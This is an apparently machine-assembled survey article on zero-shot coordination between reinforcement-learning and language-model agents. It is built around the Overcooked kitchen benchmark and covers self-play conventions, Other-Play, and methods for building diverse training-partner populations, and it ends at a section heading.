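# Language-model agents that anticipate their teammates, and why learned cooperation depends on training partners

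## Cooperating with strangers, and the kitchen game used to test it

Two cooks who have never met share a small kitchen. They cannot talk, and they have a few minutes to serve as many bowls of onion soup as they can. Nobody has told them who fetches the onions and who carries the bowls, so they may both go for onions and leave finished soup in the pot, or both go for the soup and collide. People usually sort this out after a few awkward moments, because each watches the other and gives way, but artificial agents often do not. An agent that learned the job by practising with one set of partners may do it almost perfectly with them but badly with anyone else. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, have spent years on this weakness. More recently, some of them have tried using a large language model, prompted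 to work out what its teammate is about to do and plan around that.

### Policies and returns

A *policy* is an agent's complete rule for acting. For any given situation, it gives an action or a probability for each possible action. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines the fully cooperative case as one in which all the agents receive a common reward. No agent can gain at a teammate's expense, so a team that does badly lacks either skill or coordination.

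Write π1 and π2 for the policies of two teammates. Their *expected return* is the total reward that the pair collects in one episode, averaged over everything that chance can change:

J(π1, π2) = E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ¹, aₜ²) ]

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ¹ and aₜ² are the two agents' actions, and R is the shared reward. (Some papers also discount later rewards slightly.) J depends on both policies, so an agent's cooperation score is always relative to a particular partner. Two agents can each do well with a copy of themselves and still get nothing done together. A designer who knew π2 in advance would only need to find the policy that earns the most reward with it, called its *best response*, but when the partner is a stranger, the designer does not know π2.

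### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

An older name for this problem is *ad hoc teamwork*. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues challenged their field to build an agent that could work well with unknown teammates on tasks to which each could contribute. Their opening example is a group of strangers in a foreign park who run to help an injured cyclist, with no common language and no idea who has a phone or knows first aid. They also proposed a way to compare candidate agents. The evaluator draws a team from a pool of competent agents, replaces one member at random with the candidate, and scores the team's performance. The candidate with the higher total score over many teams and tasks is the better ad hoc teammate, at least for that pool.

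In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) reduce the problem to three assumptions. The teammates have had no chance to agree on roles or train together. The agent cannot control how its teammates behave, although its actions may influence them. Everyone shares an objective, though some teammates may also have private aims that do not conflict with it.

*Zero-shot coordination* originally had a narrower meaning. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, imagined several designers who know the game but cannot agree on a strategy for it, such as rival firms whose self-driving cars will meet on the road. Each designer trains an agent separately, and the agents then play together once. In ad hoc teamwork, agents can usually learn about their teammates during the encounter, but here they have no time to do so and arrive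 with finished policies. Their partners should also be easier to coordinate with, since those partners' designers were preparing for strangers too. Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which every agent receives identical rewards.

Researchers have since used the two terms more loosely. Strouse, McKee and colleagues treat them as synonyms in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, and papers commonly use "zero-shot coordination" even when the stranger is a person, who has not optimised anything. In this wider sense, the term means cooperating well from the first episode with a partner the agent never met in training. A trained policy can still adjust during that episode if it keeps some memory of what the partner has done.

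### The kitchen game

Much of the evidence comes from one game, Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built it for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They wanted a task in which coordination was hard but standard learning algorithms still worked, and existing environments did not suit them. By November 2026, more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination had used Overcooked, according to Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*.

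Two chefs move on a grid. At every timestep each chooses one of six actions: up, down, left, right, stay put, or "interact", whose effect depends on the square the chef is facing. To make a soup, the chefs carry three onions from a dispenser to a pot, one at a time, and let them cook for 20 timesteps. One of them then fetches a dish, fills it at the pot and takes it to the serving counter. An episode lasts 400 timesteps, and each delivery earns the team 20 points, so a score of 200 means ten soups. One soup takes at least nine interactions: six to pick up the onions and put them in the pot, and one each to pick up the dish, fill it and serve the soup. Both chefs see the whole kitchen and each other, but they cannot send messages.

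Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens, or *layouts*, which still serve as the common yardstick.

| Layout | The kitchen | What it demands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | One tiny shared space where both chefs can reach everything | Moving about without colliding |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two separate halves with two shared pots between them; one chef is close to the onions, the other close to the serving counter | Taking the jobs that suit one's position |
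| Coordination Ring | A tight loop, with onions, dishes and serving counter in one corner and the pots in the opposite one | Going round in compatible directions, or giving way |
| Forced Coordination | Two separate halves: onions and dishes in one, pots and serving counter in the other | Passing everything across the counter between them |
| Counter Circuit | A longer loop around a central table | Seeing that it is quicker to pass onions over the table than to carry them round it |

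In Forced Coordination, neither chef can make a soup alone, because one has the onions and dishes while the other has the pots and the serving counter. Three onions and a dish must cross the counter between them for every soup, so if either chef stops working, or the chef at the pots ignores what the other has put down, the score stays at zero. In the other four kitchens, a capable chef can make and serve some soup even with an idle partner, provided the partner keeps out of the way.

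Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *ZSC-Eval* that Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages hardly separated the stronger training methods from the weaker, even though Forced Coordination is the kitchen with the strictest need for teamwork. They blame the simple designs, which call for too few different ways of cooperating. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that the classic kitchens mostly test whether an agent can cope with unfamiliar situations, because both chefs see everything and neither has to infer hidden facts from the other's behaviour.Like the paper, their replacement game is called OvercookedV2, and it restricts each chef's view and hides information such as the recipe.

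Scores from different papers should also be compared with care. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) notes that versions of Overcooked differ vastly in difficulty. For instance, Strouse and colleagues had their agents cook tomato soup in episodes of 540 steps, while the current release allows soups with up to three ingredients, according to PyPI's *Overcooked-AI* page.

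### Who plays the stranger

The easiest unfamiliar partners to obtain are agents from other training runs. In *self-play* an agent practises with copies of itself, and its self-play score is J(π, π). The *cross-play* score is the average when agents trained by the same method, but from different random seeds, are paired with each other. Gessler and colleagues paired each of ten such agents with the other nine, for 500 episodes per pairing. In Counter Circuit, the agents averaged 163 points in self-play and 59 in cross-play. A gap like that counts against a method, because agents that cannot work with others trained the same way are unlikely to work with people. A small gap is weaker evidence in a method's favour, because the partners may behave much like the agent being tested. Wang and colleagues compared two pools of self-play agents trained from different seeds and found them much alike.

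A *human proxy* is a model trained to imitate recorded human play. Carroll and colleagues collected about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and used behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning that predicts a person's action from the state of the game. They split the recordings in half and trained a model on each half, one as a practice partner and the other for testing. Proxies are repeatable, take very little compute to run, and get their habits from people, but they are crude. These proxies sometimes got stuck walking into each other until the researchers added a rule that forces a random move after three timesteps in the same place. They played well below human level in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. A proxy also doesn't learn anything about its partner during the game. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) points out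 that a method that trains against a human proxy can exploit a test that uses one, and its score is then a poor guide to how it would do with real players.

Agents can also be tested with real people. Carroll and colleagues recruited 60, Strouse and colleagues 114, and Zhang and colleagues 73 for their 2026 study. People can report which partner they prefer, and their preferences do not always match the scores. In Strouse and colleagues' study, two kinds of agent did not differ significantly in the number of soups they delivered with human partners, yet participants clearly preferred one of them. But such studies are too expensive to repeat after every change to an algorithm. People also adapt to their partners, so a respectable score may reflect the person's flexibility more than the agent's. In Cramped Room, Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents keep to one route to the serving counter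 even when a person stood in the way, and the people learned to step aside. They suspect that such adaptation is why their agents differed less with people than with the proxy.

To test how well the substitutes stand in for people, Wang and colleagues ranked five training methods by their scores with people and again by their scores with each substitute. They compared the rankings using Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 when two rankings agree and about 0 when they are unrelated. In Coordination Ring the coefficient was 0.90 for the human proxy and 0.70 for self-play agents. In Counter Circuit it was 0.60 for the proxy and 0.10 for self-play agents. The exact values deserve little weight, because with only five methods, swapping two neighbours lowers the coefficient from 1 to 0.90. The 0.10 is harder to dismiss, because the methods that ranked first and fourth with people traded places when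 ranked with self-play agents.

### Anticipating a teammate, or reacting to one

Suppose a pot holds two onions and needs a third. A *reactive* agent chooses its action based on the current state and what its teammate has visibly done. If nobody is carrying an onion, it goes to fetch one, and changes course if the teammate gets there first. A *proactive* agent predicts what its teammate will do next and plans around that prediction. If the teammate turns towards the onion dispenser, the agent predicts that the teammate will bring the third onion, and fetches a dish so that it is ready when the soup is.

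Recognising a teammate's current action is easy to confuse with predicting her next one. If she is already standing at the pot with an onion in hand, predicting that she will put it in hardly counts as foresight. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026), which studies language-model agents doing household tasks, scores predictions both leniently and strictly so that recognising an action under way is not mistaken for anticipating the next. A proactive agent makes its prediction explicit and bases its plan on it, whereas a trained network may carry some expectation about its partner without ever stating it. "Proactive" is also commonly used in a different sense, for assistants that offer help unasked, such as the one in *Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) that notices an email suggesting a meeting and offers to schedule it.

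In *ProAgent*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe a language-model cook that infers its teammate's intentions, and they make two separate claims. The first is that when agents learn by practice, their ability to cooperate with new teammates depends heavily on how diverse their training partners were. Strouse and colleagues had already called a diverse set of training partners the crux of the problem. The second is that a language model that anticipates its teammate avoids this dependence, because it can adapt to a stranger without any training in the task.

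Either claim could be true without the other. Diverse training partners might be decisive for trained agents while language models cooperate poorly for other reasons. A language model might also cooperate well with strangers because it has learned about kitchens and teamwork from text, with explicit prediction of its teammates' actions adding nothing. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing the same model with and without the prediction, and Szlatincsán and colleagues observe that evaluations rarely separate reacting from anticipating.

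## Why agents trained together fail with strangers

An agent's dependence on its training partners is clearest in self-play, where its only partner is a copy of itself. Self-play has produced programs that beat the best people at chess, Go and poker, but in those games the other player is an opponent. Carroll and colleagues use two tiny games to show why playing with a partner is different. In the competitive game, the agent prepares for its opponent's best reply and expects 3 points, but the opponent makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent counts on its partner to make the best move, which would earn them 8 points, but the partner makes a different move and they get 1, the worst possible result. An agent that has prepared for its opponent's best reply can only gain from a mistake, while an agent that relies on its partner to make a particular move can do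 badly if the partner makes another.

### How a convention forms

Hu and colleagues reduce the problem to a game with ten levers. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one lever. Matching on any of nine levers scores 1 point, matching on the tenth scores 0.9, and pulling different levers scores nothing.

An untrained agent pulls each lever about 10% of the time. If lever k is worth rₖ points when both agents pull it, and the partner pulls it with probability pₖ, then pulling it earns rₖpₖ points on average. That is 0.10 for an ordinary lever and 0.09 for the odd one, so the agent soon learns to avoid the odd lever. But the probabilities are never exactly equal, because training starts from random numbers. If lever 4 starts at 11%, pulling it earns 0.11, slightly more than any other lever, so the agent pulls it more often. Its partner is a copy and does the same, which raises the lever's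 value further. Eventually both always pull lever 4 and earn 1 point every time. A second training run, with different random numbers, may end on lever 7 in the same way.

Each of these agents earns a perfect 1 with itself. When two separately trained agents meet, each has settled on one of the nine ordinary levers by chance, so their expected return is

9 × (1/9 × 1/9) × 1 = 1/9 ≈ 0.11

The rules don't distinguish among the nine ordinary levers, so two strangers can't work out which of them to pull. People might settle on the leftmost lever, but Hu and colleagues rule out such cues by giving the levers no positions or names. Only the 0.9 lever is different, and two designers who see this will both choose it and earn 0.9, about eight times what they could expect from each picking an ordinary lever at random. If all ten levers paid 1, strangers could expect only 0.1, so making one lever slightly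 worse gives them a way to coordinate. This works only with a partner who reasons the same way. An agent that pulls the 0.9 lever gets nothing when paired with a self-play agent that always pulls lever 4.

The same calculation works for any cooperative game. Train n agents separately, call their policies π₁ to πₙ, and compare their average return with themselves to their average return with each other:

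Gap = (1/n) Σᵢ J(πᵢ, πᵢ) − (1/(n(n−1))) Σ_{i≠j} J(πᵢ, πⱼ)

In the lever game the expected gap is 1 − 1/9 = 8/9. Hu and colleagues found a gap nearly as large in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and spend limited hints to tell each other what they hold. Their self-play agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 with themselves and 2.52 with agents from other training runs. In one mismatched pair, the first agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and the second took the hint to mean "play your second card".

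### Using symmetries to avoid arbitrary choices

*Other-Play*, the training method that Hu and colleagues propose, removes the agent's reason to settle on an arbitrary choice. It relies on the game's *symmetries*, which are ways of relabelling its states, observations and actions that change neither how the game unfolds nor what it pays. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine ordinary levers is a symmetry. Self-play looks for the policy with the highest J(π, π). Other-Play looks for the policy with the highest

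E_φ[ J(π, φ(π)) ]

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random and φ(π) is the same policy after relabelling. An agent that always pulls lever 4 now faces a partner that always pulls some random ordinary lever, and earns 1/9. The odd lever stays where it is under every relabelling, so an agent that always pulls it earns 0.9. In practice, each agent gets its own random relabelling at the start of every training episode, and the learning algorithm stays the same.

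In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues applied Other-Play to the five card colours, which are interchangeable under the rules. This raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and left the self-play score almost unchanged at 23.93. Training the agents to predict whether their own cards were playable also raised the cross-play score, to 17.65 without Other-Play, and combining the two techniques raised it to 22.07.

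The designer has to supply the list of symmetries in advance. That is easy for card colours, but Gessler and colleagues point out that Overcooked has no universal list, because the symmetries differ from kitchen to kitchen. Other-Play also doesn't remove conventions that stay the same under every listed symmetry. One of the Hanabi agents used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works the same way however the colours are reshuffled.

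Other-Play can also fail when two strategies are tied. Suppose two players choose between two identical levers twice in a row, and happen to match the first time. "Both stay" and "both switch" then work equally well, and no relabelling of the levers turns one rule into the other. Other-Play doesn't favour either rule, so separate runs may learn different ones. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) proves that this kind of tie can keep Other-Play from the best achievable result in a two-stage lever game, and adds a rule for breaking ties.

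The gap also depends on ordinary training settings. Many learning algorithms give the agent a small bonus for keeping its choices random, so that it continues to explore. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) reports that cross-play can improve greatly, without any list of symmetries, when this bonus is much larger than usual and the agent always takes the most likely action after training. The method does not find the best symmetric policy in every game, but it means that a large gap under default settings may overstate how badly agents trained by self-play must do with strangers.

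### Self-play agents with people

Carroll and colleagues showed in 2019 that self-play agents also cooperate poorly with human partners. They first tested their Overcooked agents with a human proxy. The agents scored far less with the proxy than with themselves, but this could have meant only that the proxy was a weaker player. To check, the researchers trained another agent with the same proxy to see how much a well-matched partner could score. The self-play agents scored well below that level and struggled even to match an agent that only imitated people.

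Some of their habits were plainly conventions. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot. When a person filled the bottom one, the agent waited for the person to deliver soup from the top pot. In Coordination Ring, the agents usually relied on traffic going one way for a given part of the job, and kept colliding with anyone who came the other way until that person gave in.

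The results with real people were similar but weaker. Each person played all five kitchens with one type of agent, and the type significantly affected the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < 0.01). Agents trained with a model of human play scored higher than the self-play agents (p = 0.01). That comparison leaves out games in which the person did nothing or deliberately got in the agent's way. With those games included, the difference was not quite significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.06).

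Hu and colleagues measured a larger loss in Hanabi, with 20 members of a board game club who knew the game but were not experts. A leading self-play bot that scored 23.99 with itself averaged 9.15 with them, and 85% of its games ended early because the team had made too many mistakes. An Other-Play bot averaged 15.75 with the same people, and 45% of its games ended early for that reason. The players' inexperience therefore cannot explain all of the self-play bot's loss, though that bot came from an earlier project and may have differed from the Other-Play bot in ways besides its training method. The self-play bot had also scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so a good cross-play score within one family of agents is evidently a poor guide to performance with people.

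### Two causes of failure

In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a kitchen where two chefs have 40 steps to deliver any one of three salads. Each salad needs one ingredient from each side of a divider, and the chefs cannot talk. Nine agents, each trained alongside its own partner, succeeded in 100% of episodes with that partner but in 18.75% with partners they had not trained with.

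The chefs' choice of different salads does not fully explain the failures. Suppose each of the nine agents always makes the same salad. Even if they split as evenly as possible, three to a recipe, both agents would make the same salad in a quarter of the pairings between different runs. If disagreement over recipes were the only problem, the success rate would therefore be at least 25%. Biswas and colleagues also tested this directly by pairing agents that had settled on the same recipe, and these pairs often failed too.

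They attribute these failures to *signalling conventions*, arbitrary habits that each pair developed in training and that have nothing to do with the salad. But their test does not rule out that the agents fail because one of them is in a situation it never practised, rather than because they follow conflicting rules. For example, an agent whose partner always chopped first may never have seen the plate still empty halfway through an episode, and may not have learned what to do when it is.

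Agents fail at the lever game only because their conventions are incompatible. They see nothing before they act, so experience of more situations could not help them. Gessler and colleagues built the Button Game to show the opposite case, where agents fail only because they lack experience. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons. Each button can light one of two bulbs, an even-numbered one for a cat or an odd-numbered one for a dog. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. He can always tell the animal from whether the bulb's number is even or odd, so the players don't need to agree on which button Alice presses. Yet ten pairs trained in self-play did badly when the researchers mixed them, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

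The two causes are hard to separate in a kitchen game. *PopGen* (2026) describes a self-play cook that had specialised in serving in a version of Overcooked where somebody also has to start the pot. With a scripted partner that filled and started the pots, the cook delivered between five and six soups per episode. With each of two partners that also only served, it never touched an onion and delivered nothing, because their roles, and so their conventions, clashed. A fourth partner filled the pots but never started them. With this partner, the cook picked up a dish 22 times per episode on average but never started a pot, and again delivered nothing. Its serving role suited this partner well enough, but it had probably never needed to start a pot in training.

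### What the original kitchens measure

Carroll and colleagues had considered that agents trained with a human model might do better only because they had met a wider variety of states. They thought this unlikely, partly because of a test with a planning program. A planner computes its next move afresh from any state, so it needs no earlier experience of that state, yet theirs also did much worse with the human proxy than with itself. That evidence is limited, since they could run the planner in only two kitchens, and much of its drop in performance seemed to come from planning as if the slower proxy would move perfectly. They conceded that training on a wide enough set of states might recover most of the lost performance.

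Gessler and colleagues tested that idea six years later. They trained two groups of ten agents for the same number of steps. The first group used ordinary self-play. Before each of ten rounds of training, the researchers had the second group play in every pairing and saved every tenth state. Each agent then trained with itself, starting its episodes from randomly chosen saved states. It met situations that other agents create without training with those agents, so the group could not develop shared conventions through joint practice.

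| Kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Varied starts: self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

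Gessler and colleagues conclude that the gap in Overcooked comes mostly from poor coverage of states, and that the game is therefore unsuitable as a test of zero-shot coordination. The results in Forced Coordination support their conclusion. In the two circular kitchens, cross-play scores more than doubled and no pairing failed completely, but gaps of 71 and 44 points remained. Differing conventions may well explain some of what remained, since Coordination Ring offers two equally good directions of travel. The experiment also favors the method somewhat, because the saved states came from games among the same ten agents that later served as test partners, and a real stranger may create quite different states.

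A gap near zero doesn't make an agent robust either. Gessler and colleagues played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online and found that in Cramped Room a person could stall them by leaving dishes on several counters. The agents stood in corners or repeatedly put down an onion and picked it up.

Gessler and colleagues argue that because both chefs in the original game see everything, each can work out a good joint plan from the current state, and they clash only if they pick conflicting plans at the same time. In OvercookedV2, one chef may see the recipe while the other has to cook it. Self-play pairs invented signals, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter, that agents from outside the pair did not understand. In the simplest such kitchen, they scored 154 with their training partners and −55 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents they had not trained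 with. The score fell below zero because wrong deliveries lose points. Training from varied starting states raised the cross-play score only to −17, and Other-Play raised it to 4. Where chefs could show the recipe by starting to cook it, varied starts helped more, raising the score from 36 to 112 in the simpler kitchen, so unfamiliar states were also part of the problem there.

Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) repeat this criticism in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* and build their own benchmark on OvercookedV2. The original game does have some conventions, however. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* gives an example from Counter Circuit in which agents from one population act differently in the same situation, although their different habits may still be compatible.

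High scores with unfamiliar partners in the original kitchens therefore have two possible explanations. Training with a varied population exposes an agent to both more conventions and more states, and we cannot tell from these kitchens which of the two helped. The improvement is useful either way, because an agent that stops working when someone misplaces a dish is a bad teammate.

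## How populations of training partners are built and used

Self-play agents fail with strangers partly because they have met only one way of doing the job. The usual remedy is to train an agent with a *partner population*, a set of teammates that behave differently from one another. Most methods do this in two stages. Researchers first make K partners and freeze them, so that they stop learning. Then a new agent, the *cooperator*, practises with these partners and learns the policy π that earns the most with them on average:

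maximise (1/K) Σₖ J(π, πₖ)

Here πₖ is the k-th partner, and the policy that reaches the maximum is the best response to the population. Freezing the partners matters because they would otherwise adapt to the cooperator while it adapted to them, and the whole group could drift into a convention that outsiders don't know. Strouse and colleagues tested 32 agents that all learned together in random pairings. People delivered significantly fewer soups with these agents than with a cooperator trained on frozen partners.

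### Covering the conventions

Suppose a task has four conventions that work equally well, and that every training run, like every stranger, settles on one of them at random. The chance that at least one of K practice partners uses the stranger's convention is

1 − (3/4)^K

The figure is 25% with one partner, 68% with four and 90% with eight. Eight copies of a single partner give only 25%, however long the cooperator trains with them.

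In one of the games in *PopGen*, two agents have to meet at any one of four landmarks. *PopGen* reports five populations of four self-play agents each, which covered 2.8 of the four landmarks on average. In one population, all four agents preferred the western landmark. *PopGen* treats the incomplete coverage as a collapse into a few conventions, but chance alone is enough to explain it, because four independent random choices would cover 4 × (1 − (3/4)⁴) ≈ 2.7 landmarks on average. A larger population would have solved the problem, since with 32 agents the chance of missing a particular landmark is about 1 in 10,000.

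Adding agents to the population helps much less when every training run favors the same behavior. In *PopGen*'s kitchen, fetching onions and putting them in the pot made up 80% of the steps that self-play pairs completed, while serving rounded to 0% for all 20 agents. A cooperator that trains with such partners rarely has to fetch an onion, which is probably why the cook described earlier never touched one.

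### Seeds and snapshots

In 2021 Strouse and colleagues proposed *Fictitious Co-Play* (FCP), the simplest way to build a population. They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random seed, and kept three snapshots of each: one before training, one at half its final reward, and one at the end of training. The agents follow different conventions because of their seeds, and the snapshots add partners with different levels of skill. Saving the snapshots requires no extra training, because every agent passes through those stages.

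They also trained cooperators without the earlier snapshots, and instead tried varying the size of the partners' neural networks and whether those networks had a memory. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per episode.

| Test partner | All three snapshots | Finished agents only | Finished agents with varied networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
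| Unfamiliar self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Dropping the snapshots more than halved the score with the human proxy. Varying the networks recovered some of the loss, but didn't improve the score when the snapshots were included. The bottom row slightly favours FCP because it had practised with untrained agents, but the other two rows don't have this bias. Clumsy partners probably help because they stand in the way and leave things in odd places, so the cooperator meets many more situations, and because untrained partners leave it to do nearly all the work itself.

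FCP also scored higher with human partners than any of the rival methods (p < 0.001 for each), and the version without snapshots again did significantly worse. FCP behaved more flexibly too. In kitchens with two pots, it used both almost equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly preferred one. In every kitchen except Forced Coordination, it spent more time moving than the other agents, which suggests that it got stuck behind its partner less often. Strouse and colleagues warned that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large population, because FCP does not ensure that its training partners differ.

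### Rewarding partners for being different

Other researchers added diversity to the training objective itself. Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained n partners and a cooperator, π_C, together. Their method, TrajeDi, maximises

Σᵢ [ J(π_C, πᵢ) + J(πᵢ, πᵢ) ] + J(π_C, π_C) + α · JSD(π₁, …, πₙ)

The J terms reward each partner for doing well with itself, and the cooperator for doing well with every partner and with itself. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how well the record of a game, its *trajectory*, reveals which partner played it. It is zero if all n partners behave alike, and reaches its maximum, log n, if every trajectory identifies its player. The number α sets the weight of the JSD term. In a long game, a single odd move can make nearly identical partners look different, so TrajeDi also has a setting that makes it compare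 shorter stretches of play.

Lupu, Hu and Foerster tested this on a game in which one player picks a row of a ten-by-ten table and the other picks a column. Eight of the columns each score 1 point with only one matching row, like the levers in the earlier game, while the first column scores 1 point with either of the first two rows. Two partners can therefore play differently and still have a perfect common best response, but only if both choose the first column. Rewarding the partners for being different pushes them towards that column. Cooperators trained this way got perfect scores in cross-play. Cooperators trained with ordinary pairs of partners did only slightly better than chance, and no better than agents that had trained alone.

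A fuller paper with the same title, by Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021), applied the method to Hanabi. They started from agents already trained with Other-Play, which scored 23.65 out of 25 in cross-play. A best response to a pool of such agents scored 23.66, so the population alone gave almost no improvement. Adding the diversity term raised the score to 24.09.

*Maximum Entropy Population-based training* (MEP) uses a measure that is cheaper to compute. Comparing every pair of partners takes about n² calculations, so Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, averaged the partners' policies instead and measured the entropy, or unpredictability, of the result:

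π̄(a|s) = (1/n) Σᵢ πᵢ(a|s)

H(π̄) = −Σₐ π̄(a|s) log π̄(a|s)

In training, each partner receives the usual reward plus a bonus of −α log π̄(a|s), which is larger the less often the population as a whole takes that action.

The entropy of the partners' average policy can't distinguish partners that differ from one another from partners that act at random. If one partner always turns left and another always turns right, their average is an even split. Two partners that each toss a coin have the same average, although the cooperator has nothing to learn from telling them apart. This problem seems to have arisen in Counter Circuit, where the two largest bonuses that Zhao and colleagues tried produced an entropy of 1.791, almost the maximum for six actions (ln 6 ≈ 1.792). Five deterministic partners could reach at most ln 5 ≈ 1.609, so some of the entropy must have come from randomness within the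 partners. Zhao and colleagues also noticed random behavior in their video, where one agent drops an onion in a random spot.

When paired with a human proxy, MEP with a population of five scored higher than FCP with a population of ten in all five of the original kitchens. When paired with real people, it scored about as well on average as two people playing together. In Coordination Ring, the MEP agent carried soup in either direction, depending on where the person stood.

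### Partners with preferences of their own

These partners differ, but they have all learned to maximise the same reward, and people often want something else. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this problem in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, using a kitchen where the chefs can make either onion or tomato soup. The tomatoes are far away, so every partner in an FCP population learned to cook onions. When its teammate preferred tomatoes, the FCP cooperator kept adding onions to the pot, and the mixed soup was worth nothing.

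Their method, *Hidden-Utility Self-Play* (HSP), gives each partner a private reward:

R_w(s, a¹, a²) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_mφ_m

Each φ records whether an event has just happened, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and each w is a randomly drawn weight. A negative weight on onions and a positive one on tomatoes produces a partner that cooks tomatoes. Each partner trains alongside an agent that maximises the ordinary reward, and then joins the population. Many random rewards lead to similar behaviour, so Yu and colleagues count how often each partner causes each event and keep a set whose counts differ widely.

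They also prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward makes it optimal. This does not guarantee that a learning algorithm will find that way of playing. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, satisfies the theorem for every policy because it makes them all equally good, but it gives the algorithm no reason to find the one you want. In practice, the behaviors the population covers depend on which events the designer lists. Covering a chef who always walks clockwise, for example, would require an event for walking clockwise. The theorem also does not cover people who adapt to their partner.

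HSP scored higher than competing methods when paired with human proxies, scripted partners and real people, and participants rated it the most helpful. Later, *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) combined HSP with TrajeDi by training a separate TrajeDi population under each of several reward schemes. The resulting cooperators then vote on every move.

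### Partners that clash

A kitchen offers many routes from the onions to the pot. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) points out that a statistical measure such as TrajeDi's counts two chefs as different when they take different routes to do the same job, even though a teammate could treat them alike. Its own method, CoMeDi, ignores how the partners move and looks at how badly they score together. It adds partners one at a time. For each candidate π, it finds the existing partner π_j with which the candidate scores highest, and then trains the candidate to maximise

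J(π, π) − λ₁ J(π, π_j) + λ₂ J_mix(π, π_j)

A candidate partner should score well when paired with a copy of itself and badly when paired with its closest match in the population. Under this criterion, taking a different route no longer counts as diversity if it doesn't affect the score.

A candidate trained to score badly with an existing partner can learn to recognise a partner that isn't its copy and stop working, which lowers the joint score without creating a new convention. The *mixed-play* term, J_mix, discourages this. The candidate starts an episode with the existing partner, and at a random moment a copy of the candidate takes that partner's place. Only rewards after the switch count, so the candidate must be able to continue from whatever state the kitchen is in. If it still scores badly with the existing partner, that is more likely to reflect a real clash of conventions.

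While the other methods train a best response, CoMeDi's cooperator practises with itself and imitates recordings of each partner playing with a copy of itself. *PopGen* notes that such a cooperator covers only the conventions already in the population.

In each round, COLE (Cooperative Open-ended Learning, 2023) uses low scores between partners to find the members of the population that are hardest for the others to cooperate with, then trains a new member to do better with them. Later tests of ProAgent compared it with COLE, FCP and MEP agents.

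### Choosing whom to practise with

Once the population is ready, the simplest way to train the cooperator is to draw a partner at random for each episode, with equal chances. FCP does this. Zhao and colleagues object that an agent trained to maximise its average score can concentrate on easy partners, which bring in most of the reward, and neglect difficult ones. Their alternative ranks the partners from 1, the one with which the cooperator currently scores highest, to K, the one with which it scores lowest, and draws partner k with probability

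p(k) = rank(k)^β / Σⱼ rank(j)^β

With four partners and β = 1, the easiest partner plays in 10% of episodes and the hardest in 40%. Setting β to zero gives all partners an equal chance. With a very large β, the cooperator nearly always trains with its hardest partner, so it maximises its lowest score instead of its average. Removing either this *prioritised sampling* or the entropy bonus lowered MEP's scores with the human proxy.

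A low score with a partner doesn't always mean the cooperator has something to learn from it. An untrained partner that wanders at random will rank near the bottom however well the cooperator handles it, so it takes up training time that could have gone to a difficult but competent partner. Zhao and colleagues included such untrained partners in their population.

The cooperator can also train with more partners than the population contains. *PECAN* (Lou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) creates a new partner in each round of training by mixing the policies of existing ones in random proportions. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* trains a generative model on recorded play by simulated agents or people, then samples partners from it.

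### Why one policy can be mediocre with everyone

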